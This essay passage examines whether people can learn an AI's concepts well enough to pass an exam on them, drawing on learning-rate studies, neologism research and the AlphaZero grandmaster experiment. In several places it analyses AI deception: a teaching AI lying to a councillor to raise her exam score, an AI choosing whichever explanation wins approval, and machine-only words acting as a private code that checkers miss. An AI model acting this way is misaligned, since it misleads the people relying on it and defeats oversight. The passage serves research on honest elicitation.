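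Even a long exam may not identify the true reason. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sketch a proof that someone who does not check the full record of a decision's computation cannot tell which of several consistent explanations is correct. An AI with a good model of that person can then choose the explanation most likely to win approval. The exam limits this choice to explanations that lead to correct answers on its questions.

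### Questions with no human wording

Some questions may be about a machine concept that no one can put into ordinary words. Suppose the AI's model of the lake has a category called state 17, which depends on thousands of measurements and has no simpler definition. One question in the set is whether the mill bay will be in state 17 on a given day.

The translating AI could leave the question as it is, but then the councillor would have to guess. It could list all the measurements and how they combine, but she could not use the list. Or it could substitute the nearest familiar question. For example, the AI could ask, "Will the water in the mill bay be safe to drink?" if the water there is safe on most days when the bay is in state 17 and unsafe on most other days.

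Suppose the two questions have the same answer 80 per cent of the time. If the councillor learned exactly when the water was safe, she would score 80 per cent, because the designers mark her answers against state 17. The teaching AI shares the translating AI's prior, so it can predict how the translating AI will reword the question. It could raise her score to 100 per cent by telling her that the water is safe whenever the bay is in state 17, but she would then be wrong about the drinking water one day in five. A poor translation therefore gives the teaching AI a reason to lie to her about something she understands and cares about.

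### Keeping to familiar questions

If the designers remove every question about state 17, the teaching AI no longer has this reason to lie. Christiano and colleagues similarly restrict their own problem, which they call narrow elicitation. They want honest answers only to questions that people already understand and whose answers would be clear to anyone who knew what was happening. They accept that important events may occur that people cannot ask about.

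They think there is a good chance that this is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. People do not need new concepts to ask whether they are alive, healthy and free to go on learning. If the answer becomes ambiguous, something has already gone wrong. As long as people are safe, they can leave the harder questions to their wiser future selves.

They also explain that an unfamiliar cause matters when the listener would otherwise accept a false explanation. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10 and he says 7. If tiny machines in his brain led him to choose it, the AI may still call the choice random, because Alice had no better explanation in mind. But if she asks him for the capital of France and a machine makes him say "Paris", it would be false to say that he answered from what he learned at school. The AI does not have to describe the machine and can say that something happened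 that is beyond her understanding, as long as it does not confirm the ordinary explanation.

An exam could use the same idea. Alongside questions about whether the diamond is there, it could include one about whether the diamond looks the same as yesterday because nobody has touched it. The owner could learn the answer without learning anything about transistors.

Armstrong's remark that an AI might simply answer understandable questions applies here, but only the exam rewards the AI for leaving the person with beliefs she can use when the AI is not there to ask. The restriction doesn't provide an answer key. If the AI's model has no variable for the diamond, someone has to open the case and look, so the exam works best on familiar questions that people can eventually check.

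Narrow elicitation misses harms that no familiar question would reveal along the way. The researchers describe a ten-second advert, chosen with great skill, that leads a man to devote his life to making paperclips five years later. He never notices anything wrong, and an exam held the day after the advert would find nothing unusual. Narrow elicitation cannot distinguish a plan like this from ordinary chance, so the researchers suggest instead comparing the many futures that looked equally good to him beforehand. If he rejects paperclips in nearly all of them, the advert is suspect.

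### Whether some concepts are permanently out of reach

If people could learn the concepts behind the excluded questions, the teaching AI might be able to put those questions back in the exam. But Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people will never be able to understand some of a superintelligent AI's decisions. He claims that some decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation.

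His example is an AI that decides mortgage applications by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all the facts and their weights is accurate but not useful to the applicant. An explanation that mentions only the two with the most weight is clear, but it leaves out 98 facts that also contributed and could have changed the decision.

He supports this with a counting argument from the theory of data compression. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If each decision, together with the data and model behind it, corresponds to such a string, some decisions have no complete explanation shorter than the string itself. The mathematics is correct, but it does not show that the decisions people care about are among these. A string that cannot be shortened may also be short enough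 to learn in full.

An exam also does not require complete accuracy. If the two main facts about a mortgage applicant predicted the AI's decision 90 per cent of the time, a person who knew only those two of the 100 facts would score 90 per cent on new applicants. Rejected applicants among the other 10 per cent might reasonably object, however, because the two facts would not explain their rejections.

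Yampolskiy also predicts a barrier at concepts that would require an IQ of about 250, since no one has ever scored that high. This argument is weak because IQ ranks people against one another and does not measure how much reasoning a concept takes. His point about memory is stronger. People hold about seven items in short-term memory, so a machine that held a trillion would seem unlimited to them. But he concedes that this barrier is practical, and that people might in theory overcome it with infinite time.

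Two years later, Brcic and Yampolskiy surveyed impossibility results in AI and listed both of his claims as unproven. They note that the arguments treat an explanation as a proof, so known limits on proofs carry over. They add that limits specific to humans do not seem well researched or measured.

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued for a limit on human understanding that no amount of time would remove. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. A rat is closed to things that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey is closed to things that people can grasp. McGinn sees no reason why people should be the exception, and he argues that they are closed to whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness. People know consciousness only through introspection and the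 brain only through observation, and in his view no concept built from either would let them grasp the link between the two.

On this view, an AI that formed concepts differently might grasp something that no lesson could convey to a person. However, nobody can explain anything to a rat in words, while people regularly use language and mathematics to learn concepts far from anything they have seen, such as curved spacetime. This difference makes the rat a poor guide to the limits of human learning, though it does not show that people can learn everything.

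The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite position in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. His argument draws on the theory of computation, in which any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs if it has enough time and memory. People are slow and forgetful, but they can make up for this with paper, computers and other tools. Deutsch compares belief in a barrier that no tool could overcome to belief in the supernatural.

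A critic could reply that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. A clerk could work through a neural network's arithmetic by hand and might still have no idea why the answer was right. At one multiplication a second, without sleep, a billion multiplications would take about 32 years. Deutsch's claim is about explanations, and it applies to the network only if the network has an explanation simpler than the arithmetic.

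Neither philosophical position determines what someone can learn before an exam. If McGinn is right about a concept, the person's score on it will stay at chance however long they study, whereas if Deutsch is right, it will eventually rise, though possibly not until after the council has voted. For a hard enough concept, both would expect the score to still be at chance after two hours. The learnability ceiling depends on how quickly people learn, which researchers have to measure.

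Tools also complicate the exam. If the councillor had a laptop that ran the AI's own model, she could copy its answer to each question, and her perfect score would be no evidence of understanding. If the designers forbade all tools, they would underestimate what she could work out with a map and a calculator. They should probably allow the tools that she understands how to use and will have when she makes her decision.

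### New words for machine concepts

People have no word for a concept that only a machine has, even if they could learn it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim of Google DeepMind argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people should coin words for such concepts, as they do for their own new ideas. They think a good new word is general enough to be useful in many situations and specific enough to be informative. It also discourages people from assuming that a pattern in a machine matches the human idea it resembles. When OpenAI's researchers found a "sentiment neuron" in a network, the name suggested that it tracked what people mean by sentiment, but what it tracked probably differed in ways that nobody had yet described.

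The paper answers the objection that larger models will come to share human concepts. Its authors expect the gap to widen as machines surpass people, since people do not yet know how to do what such machines will do. This does not quite follow, because a machine could outperform people with familiar concepts and a much better memory. They also consider the view that existing words are enough. They agree that ordinary language might be able to describe any concept, but the description could be very long. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not form words like "houseboat".

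People can have a name for a concept without understanding it, as the researchers acknowledge. They say a successful new word must refer to something just beyond what people already understand, and cite the chess grandmasters who learned concepts from the program AlphaZero. In the lake exam, if the translating AI called state 17 "brell", the councillor would still have to learn to recognise brell, which might take as much study time as before. The word would save time only in later lessons that used it.

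The researchers tested a way to give new words to a language model, which stores each word as a list of numbers. They adjusted only the new word's numbers until prompts containing it produced the kind of response they wanted. In most of their experiments, the word stood for a human idea, such as a long or varied answer. In one, they instead trained a word on answers that Google's Gemma model itself had rated highly. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 when they asked for answers that were "extremely not" good. By reading the two sets, people could see that Gemma rated effusive language highly and refusals poorly. This is a modest insight into the model's preferences, and it concerns qualities that people could already name.

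Later that year Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked Gemma to explain new words they had taught it. They had trained one of these words to produce single-sentence answers, and Gemma listed "lack" as one of its synonyms. When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also cut the median response of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because they reliably change a model's behaviour in a way that people would not expect from their ordinary meaning.

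Other examples are less striking. "Unrivaled" made answers more flattering and "tiny" made them more often wrong, but each moved the model only about a quarter of the way to the behaviour in the training examples. Some of these synonyms may also be by-products of the training method. For instance, the researchers gave the word for short answers the same starting numbers as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact" and "precise". That would not explain "lack", although a person might guess that a "lack answer" is missing something.

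Longer descriptions worked better than single synonyms. The researchers gave Gemma a questionnaire about each new word, had Gemini condense the replies into an instruction, and put the instruction in place of the word. Across seven simple concepts, the new words themselves closed 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples. The instructions closed 83 per cent, and the best single synonyms closed 39 per cent. Like Armstrong's exam, this procedure tests an explanation by what the listener can then do, but here the listener is a machine. To find out whether the instructions also inform people, researchers would have to ask people who had read them to predict the model's responses.

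One way to check for a private code is to have a separately built AI reword some of the questions. Machine-only synonyms make this check less reliable, because the second AI might share the code, particularly if it came from the same company. For example, "lack" meant brevity to both Gemma and Gemini. It would be safer to have a human expert reword the questions, because a code that uses ordinary English words in a machine's sense would not work with someone who reads them in the usual way.

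An AI can use an unfamiliar word for a familiar concept. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained a new word to make the model Mistral 7B produce answers suitable for schoolchildren. When they asked the model to describe such answers, it sometimes used words that do not exist, including "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily". It defined "poornessily" as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. The researchers suspect that these words were failed attempts to produce the new word, which had never appeared in a response during training. An examiner who saw only "poornessily" might have concluded that the AI had a concept no person could grasp.

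## Measured rates of human learning

The most detailed figures on how much study students need come from teaching software, which records every attempt at every problem. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.3 million attempts by nearly 7,000 students in mathematics, science and language courses, from late elementary school to college.

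### Practice needed to master one item

The researchers split each course into knowledge components, which are single skills that a student can learn separately, such as knowing to multiply before subtracting in 30 − 2 × 8. For each skill, they estimated how much the chance of a correct answer rose with each practice attempt. The software corrected mistakes immediately and offered explanations, so attempts included instruction as well as practice.

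Most students had already had a lecture or reading on the topic, and they began practice with about 65 per cent correct. Each attempt added about 2.5 percentage points. The number of attempts a student needs to reach 80 per cent, which the researchers count as mastery, is

*n* = (ln(0.8/0.2) − *θ*) / *δ*

Here *θ* is the starting level and *δ* is the gain per attempt, both in log odds (the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones). The median values, *θ* = 0.638 and *δ* = 0.09, give an *n* of about 8.3 attempts. The researchers also calculated *n* separately for each of their 27 datasets, which gave a median of 7.24 and a mean of 12.27.

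Prior knowledge made more difference than learning speed. Students a quarter of the way up the ranking for initial knowledge needed about 13 attempts per skill, while those three quarters of the way up needed fewer than 4. Students at the same two points in the ranking for learning speed needed 7.9 and 6.9. Learning rates varied about seven times as widely between skills as between students. If the town in the lake example wanted someone to learn the AI's account quickly, it would do better to choose a person who already knew about lakes than a generally fast learner.

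*Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* (Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, 2024) found similarly small differences in speed among more than 15,000 school students learning geometry with a program called MATHia. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* found that preparation in mathematics strongly affected where chemistry students at two-year colleges started but hardly affected how fast they improved.

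However, the small spread may partly result from which attempts the researchers included. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) refitted the model to 20 of the original datasets using only each student's first ten attempts at a skill. The estimated spread in learning speed rose by a median of 118 per cent, and average speed by 18 per cent, while the spread in initial knowledge hardly changed. People tend to improve quickly at first and then level off, so a straight line fitted to 200 attempts is flatter than one fitted to ten. Some programs also move students on once they have mastered a skill, so they record few attempts by the fastest learners.

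If both increases applied to the typical figures from 2023, the gap between a slower and a faster student would grow from one or two attempts to about three, still much smaller than the gap of more than nine attempts between students with weak and strong initial knowledge. The replication by Simpson and colleagues does not resolve the criticism, because it used the same model on full practice records.

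The figure of seven attempts also does not apply to all material. In the MATHia topics, the average gain per attempt ranged from 0.16 to 0.48 log odds, roughly two to five times the earlier median. At the highest rate, a student who started at 65 per cent would reach mastery in two attempts.

Skycak also objects, in *Critique of Paper*, that the count starts only after the initial instruction, so a student who learns much more from the lecture can appear to learn at the same rate as one who learns little from it. In Armstrong's exam, the initial instruction is the AI's lesson, so the count would leave out what the student learns from it. The records also cover only hours or weeks, so they are a poor guide to what a student will remember a year later.

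### How fast people take in information

Counting attempts requires deciding what one item is. Counting bits, as in information theory, avoids this problem. One bit is enough information to answer a question with two equally likely answers, the kind of question in Armstrong's exam.

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that a normal adult has retained around a billion bits of information from experience. He based his estimates on measured rates of learning and forgetting, and on how much information people need for tasks that rely on memory. In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, an essay about this work, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle writes that people remembered close to two bits per second whether the material was visual, verbal or musical. Over a lifetime that amounts to a few hundred megabytes, though Merkle considers the estimate accurate only to within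 a factor of ten.

People can act on information somewhat faster than they can store it permanently. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects measurements from typing, video games, memory contests and laboratory tasks, and concludes that people handle about 10 bits per second. An expert typist, for example, types ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. The record holder for memorising random binary digits learned 1,467 digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds reached about 18 bits per second.

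These rates limit what a person can learn in a lifetime far more than the brain's storage capacity does. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. They estimate that the brain's connections could store at most about 50 terabytes, more than ten thousand times as much.

A direct link between brain and computer might not help much. Zheng and Meister expect that a person with a brain implant would still communicate at about 10 bits per second. Similarly, *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) argues that a faster connection may not help a person form the next thought or decision any sooner.

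A rate in bits counts only differences that affect the result of a task. In typing, it counts which key is pressed but not how hard. The measure also ignores difficulty. A theorem stated in 300 characters of English contains about 300 bits, and someone who can read it in half a minute may still need years to understand it.

For this reason, estimates based on bits and on practice attempts can give very different study times. Suppose the lake's 146,000 water levels followed no pattern, so that each was a separate yes-or-no fact. At two bits per second, the councillor would need about 20 hours to memorise them. At seven attempts per fact and a minute per attempt, she would need more than 17,000 hours. The lower figure is surely too optimistic, because few people could memorise random digits for 20 hours and remember them all. The higher figure is too pessimistic, because it treats each yes-or-no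 fact as a skill she must practise. Practice attempts are the better guide for rules that she must apply to new cases.

### Longer training and narrower experts

Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of experts has more to learn before it can add anything new. He tested this with US patents from 1975 to 1999. Among inventors who first appeared in the records between ages 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields.

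Jones searched a public website for the birth dates of 224,000 inventors and found a unique match for about 56,000. They were not a random sample, but adjusting for the differences he could observe had little effect on the trend. Age at first patent is an indirect measure of training because it doesn't capture hours of study or what the inventor learned. It could also rise because degrees take longer for reasons unrelated to how much there is to know.

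Jones also compared fields by the depth of their knowledge, which he measured by tracing each patent's citations back through earlier patents. People in deeper fields made their first inventions at about the same age as everyone else, although he had expected them to train for longer. They had narrower specialities and worked in larger teams. Jones explains this by supposing that people choose careers partly for the income and will accept only about the same amount of education in any field, so they learn a smaller part of a deeper field.

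This suggests that for a deep enough subject, the town would have to examine several specialists, each on a different part. Jones gives the example of the team that invented the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin. If an AI taught each member of such a team truthfully about their own part but lied about how the parts fitted together, all of them could pass. The exam's designers would need questions that nobody could answer from one speciality alone, and someone with time to learn enough of each part to answer them.

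### The hours needed for a thousand items

Suppose the AI's account of the lake consists of 1,000 separate items, such as how one bay departs from the sandbar rule in May. At 7.24 attempts per item, the councillor needs 7,240 attempts. Koedinger and colleagues do not give a time per attempt, but if each takes one minute, including feedback, the practice takes about 121 hours, or six weeks at 20 hours a week. If the AI spends two minutes introducing each item, that adds 33 hours.

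If she has only ten hours before the vote, she can master about 65 of the 1,000 items. Under the earlier score model, that would raise her expected exam score from 50 per cent to less than 53.

Mastery of single items is also a low standard if the questions combine them. Suppose the answer to a question depends on five items, and the councillor has an independent 80 per cent chance of getting each one right. She gets all five right only 33 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per item, the figure rises to 77 per cent. By the formula above, a typical student needs about 26 attempts per item to reach 95 per cent, which brings the total practice time to about 430 hours. That estimate is probably too low, since learning usually slows as people improve.

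The total can also be much smaller, because few subjects consist of unrelated items. Koedinger and colleagues illustrate this with six arithmetic steps, including the multiplication in 30 − 2 × 8. If practice on any step helped equally with all the others, the six would amount to one skill. If multiplication and subtraction were separate, there would be two skills, and if the order of the operations also mattered, there would be four. If practising one step never helped with another, there would be six. The researchers chose between these descriptions by checking which best predicted students' answers.

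If the 1,000 items about the lake turned out to follow from 250 rules, the practice would fall to a quarter. Prior knowledge could reduce it further:

| Student and subject | Items to learn | Attempts per item | Hours of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak initial knowledge, no shared rules | 1,000 | 13.13 | 219 |
| Typical student, no shared rules | 1,000 | 7.24 | 121 |
| Strong initial knowledge, no shared rules | 1,000 | 3.66 | 61 |
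| Typical student, shared rules | 250 | 7.24 | 30 |
| Strong initial knowledge, shared rules | 250 | 3.66 | 15 |

The same account of the lake could therefore take one person 15 hours to learn and another 219. These figures are based on the assumption that a rule takes no more practice than a single fact, which will often be untrue. They also include only practice of the rules themselves, and a student may need more practice to recognise which rule applies to a new case.

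Chunking, the grouping of several things into one familiar unit, saves time in a similar way. Zheng and Meister note that expert typists slow down sharply when typing random characters. A random letter carries 4.7 bits, so at 10 bits per second a typist could type only about two a second, compared with ten letters of ordinary English. The rate in bits is the same, but years of reading have made most of each English word predictable. A hydrologist might likewise take in "backwater behind a bar" as one unit, while the councillor has to learn several separate facts.

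However, chunks take time to build, and they work only on material that has the right pattern. Knowing English well does not help someone type random letters.

### AI as a tutor and as a substitute

An AI could also reduce study time by teaching better than people do. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. For one lesson, half the students worked at home with an AI tutor while the others attended a class built around solving problems together. For the next lesson, they swapped. The median test score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the AI tutoring. The students spent a median of 49 minutes with the tutor, and the class took 60 minutes.

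By these figures, students gained nearly three times as much per minute from the tutor. If the same ratio held for the 1,000 items about the lake, 121 hours of practice would fall to about 42. But the trial covered only two lessons and tested students soon after they learned the material. Course staff had also designed the tutor around their own teaching methods and given it step-by-step solutions, so it did not have to work out the physics itself.

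*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial with less encouraging results, in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Other students used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away answers. They did 127 per cent better in practice than students without AI, but scored about the same on the exam.

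In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss in learning among working programmers. They asked 52 people to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the group without it, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

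Within the AI group, people who handed most of the work to the assistant tended to score below 40 per cent. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about code it had written, tended to score 65 per cent or more. The subgroups were small. People also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or capable programmers.

The results of Koedinger and colleagues suggest why the two uses of AI have opposite effects. Students improve by attempting a problem, finding out what they got wrong and trying again. A good tutor gives them more attempts per hour and better feedback on each. An assistant that does the work for them takes away this practice, and students have less reason to try the work themselves as the assistant gets better at it.

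Armstrong's reward for correct answers favours tutoring, but most commercial assistants have to satisfy users who want a job finished. Relying on such assistants could make the exam harder to use, even if the teaching AI is a good tutor. If the town's engineers had let an assistant do their calculations for ten years, they might start the AI's lesson with weak knowledge and need 13 attempts per item instead of 4.

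### Knowledge that no one has taught before

In all of these studies, teachers already understood the material. Generations of them had named its parts, put them in a workable order and learned which mistakes to expect. Courses also leave out most of what students can't learn in reasonable time, so the datasets contain few skills that would take hundreds of attempts. The median of seven therefore describes material chosen partly because students can learn it.

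None of this has been done for a machine concept. The calculation for the lake needs the number of items and the number of attempts per item, and both are unknown for a machine concept. The number of items depends on the learner, because researchers find it by checking which tasks become easier for students after they practice others. Two cases that an AI treats as the same may look unrelated to a person, who would then have to learn each separately.

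People may need only a few examples to learn some machine concepts, because the AI might have noticed a simple pattern that people had overlooked, like the sandbar. A concept like state 17, which depends on thousands of measurements, might take far more practice. Even 100 attempts would take less than two hours, which most people could spare for one important idea. A thousand such concepts would take nearly 1,700 hours, and a person's accuracy on some might stay at chance however long they practised.

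Reliable feedback is also hard to get. Teaching software can correct a student because someone has already worked out the right answer. With a new machine concept, the AI may be the only source of corrections until the predicted events happen. A person could then become very good, through practice, at agreeing with the AI whether or not it was right.

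## The experiment that taught AlphaZero's ideas to chess grandmasters

A chess experiment is the closest existing trial of an exam on knowledge that only a machine had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted ideas from a chess program and showed examples of them to four of the world's best players. They then tested the players on new positions.

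AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that explores where those moves lead. It plays far better than any person, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal representations. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have.

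### Finding a concept inside the network

Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a list of numbers. Layer 19, where the researchers did much of their searching, produces 16,384 numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

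Suppose a layer had only three numbers. A position from a line of play that AlphaZero preferred might give (5, 1, 2), and the matching position from a line it rejected might give (2, 1, 3). The weights (1, 0, 0) score these positions 5 and 2, so they separate the two lines using only the first number.

AlphaZero's search supplies the pairs of lines, because it keeps a record of the sequences it considered and how good each one looked. For each concept, the researchers solved this problem:

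minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*

Here *v* is the list of weights, and *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the network's numbers after *t* moves of the preferred line and the inferior one. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and keeping it small sets most weights to zero, which is why such a direction is called sparse. The gap has to exceed some minimum, since a list of zeros would otherwise satisfy every condition. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something. The researchers also added inferior lines that branch off later in the sequence, so a direction is less likely to fit by accident.

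The researchers searched positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it would be expected to take about 61 per cent of the points in a match. Any difference between the two was probably something AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The search produced many directions. The researchers reported that some or many of these represented known ideas or applied to only one position, so they discarded most of the directions before involving any people.

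The researchers first tested whether another AI could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. The same student improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of examples, one student reached a level that would otherwise have required between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of training by self-play. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

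The second filter selected for novelty. The researchers derived one set of basic directions from grandmasters' games and another from AlphaZero's, then tried to rebuild each concept from each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set gave the closer match no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

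The novelty test is indirect, because an idea can be rare in human games even if grandmasters already know it. They may seldom have a chance to use it, or they may distrust it. The players' reactions are some independent evidence that the ideas were new to them, since they called certain moves "something new" and "not natural".

### What the grandmasters did

The four players, who included current and former world champions, ranked in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally rated players. Each studied three or four concepts, and attempted four puzzles per concept before the lesson and about four after it. No two players had the same set of concepts, and the experiment covered 13 in all.

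In the first phase, the players looked for the best move in each puzzle. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or third phase at random and never told the players what the concepts were or which one a puzzle belonged to. They reported a total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player, which apparently counts the first set twice because it appeared in two phases.

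The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives time limits of two hours for the first phase, one hour for study and two hours for the last phase. That left 15 to 20 minutes to study each concept. According to the preprint, players got no credit for finding the right move for the wrong reason. This makes the test harder to pass by luck than a yes-or-no exam, but someone has to judge the players' reasoning.

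| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

These counts come from the published version. The preprint gave only percentages, including 44 per cent for the fourth player's final score, which would be 7 of 16. The published table has 7 of 15 but still lists the gain as 6 percentage points, so one of those two figures is probably wrong, though the difference barely affects the total.

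All four players improved, but some of the world's best players still missed more than half the puzzles after studying. They also needed little study time because they had already spent decades learning chess. An amateur would need years of chess before 20 minutes with these positions would help much.

### One idea that a player learned

Schut and colleagues describe one concept in detail. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

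In one of the first-phase puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, where Black will want to chase it away with a pawn. The bishop then drops back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. White has gained because the pawn that chased the bishop used to help shelter Black's king and can't move back.

A few moves later, White gives up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a bishop and a knight, which by the usual count trades nine points for six. Players usually sacrifice a queen to force a win within a few moves. Here there is no quick win, and White continues to bring out more pieces. White stands better with Black's pawn on its new square, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had never moved.

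The second puzzle looks quite different. White makes a modest queen move that prepares to give up a pawn in front of White's king, where players are taught to keep their pawns. The researchers describe the common idea as a quiet move that improves a piece's position and prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice. They warn that this description may not capture the whole concept, and that it is not obvious exactly what the examples have in common. The grandmaster had to infer the concept from four such positions.

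Another concept was even harder to put into words. In the example, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened king, and most players would attack. AlphaZero withdraws the queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This is slow and gives Black time to recover, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". Someone could memorise that phrase and still not know when to retreat, so players have to learn the concept mostly from examples.

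### Concepts that brought no improvement

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The other five concepts may have been too hard for the players to learn in the time they had, but four puzzles before and four after are too few to show this. The researchers mention that puzzles varied in difficulty, that some concepts may be harder to teach, and that players may have overthought their answers. A player who learned a little about a concept and then drew harder puzzles could easily have scored lower than before.

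The gains are also uncertain. The paper reports an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. For whole-number changes with that average and eight rises, three ties and two falls, the smallest possible standard error is about 0.32. With a standard error of 0.32, chance alone would produce an average change this large about one time in fifty. The result is still encouraging, but much less secure than the reported standard error implies.

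### Other reasons the scores might have risen

The AI student also studied random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison, but the grandmasters had no control group. They needed one because if another group had spent the hour on AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and improved just as much, the specific concepts would not explain the gain.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge one such possibility, that the lesson prompted players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They think top players are less susceptible to this because they already look for such moves. That is reasonable, but in most of the first-phase puzzles, the natural move was wrong, and anyone who saw the solutions would notice. A player who became suspicious of natural moves might do better in the third phase for that reason alone.

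The researchers could have done more to separate knowledge of specific concepts from a general suspicion of obvious moves. Each player had studied different concepts, so the third phase could have included puzzles on concepts that only another player had been taught. Improvement on those puzzles would have suggested general suspicion, because the player hadn't studied the concepts behind them. The researchers could also have included a few positions in which the obvious move is best, since a player who had merely become suspicious would start getting them wrong.

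Luck may also explain part of the improvement. The first grandmaster, who solved none of the initial 12 puzzles, accounts for 5 of the 11 extra correct answers. A player who normally solves a fifth of such puzzles would miss all 12 about 7 per cent of the time, and would then probably do better on a new set without any lesson. The other three players together improved from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, or from about 33 per cent to 49 per cent.

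### Agreement with AlphaZero as the right answer

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. In Armstrong's terms, the exam was marked against the AI's own posterior, *P'*. This is a sensible standard for chess because AlphaZero is so much stronger than any person, although a player who found a different but equally strong move would get no credit. As in Armstrong's design, a good student would also learn any mistakes the AI made.

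The experiment also did not test honesty. AlphaZero was not rewarded for the players' answers and did not help design the lesson. The researchers selected the examples and showed the players its calculations, so AlphaZero had no opportunity to mislead them. The experiment does support a precondition of Armstrong's scheme, that studying a machine's unfamiliar ideas can improve a person's answers to new questions.

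Chess players, unlike the councillor in the lake example, can also play through a line move by move and look for Black's best reply. Players this strong, at least, might therefore notice that a lesson was false while they were being taught it.

### What the teachability filter removed

The grandmasters were shown only concepts that had passed a test of teachability, in which another AI had to learn them from examples. The concepts that failed are probably among the hardest for people to learn too, so the 8 improvements out of 13 do not measure the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that people could learn. They are evidence that some people can learn some machine concepts in a short time.

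The rejected 97.6 per cent of directions were not necessarily unlearnable either. Many may have been accidents of the mathematics, or rules that fitted a single position, with no real idea behind them. So the filter gives neither a lower nor an upper limit on the share of machine knowledge above the learnability ceiling.

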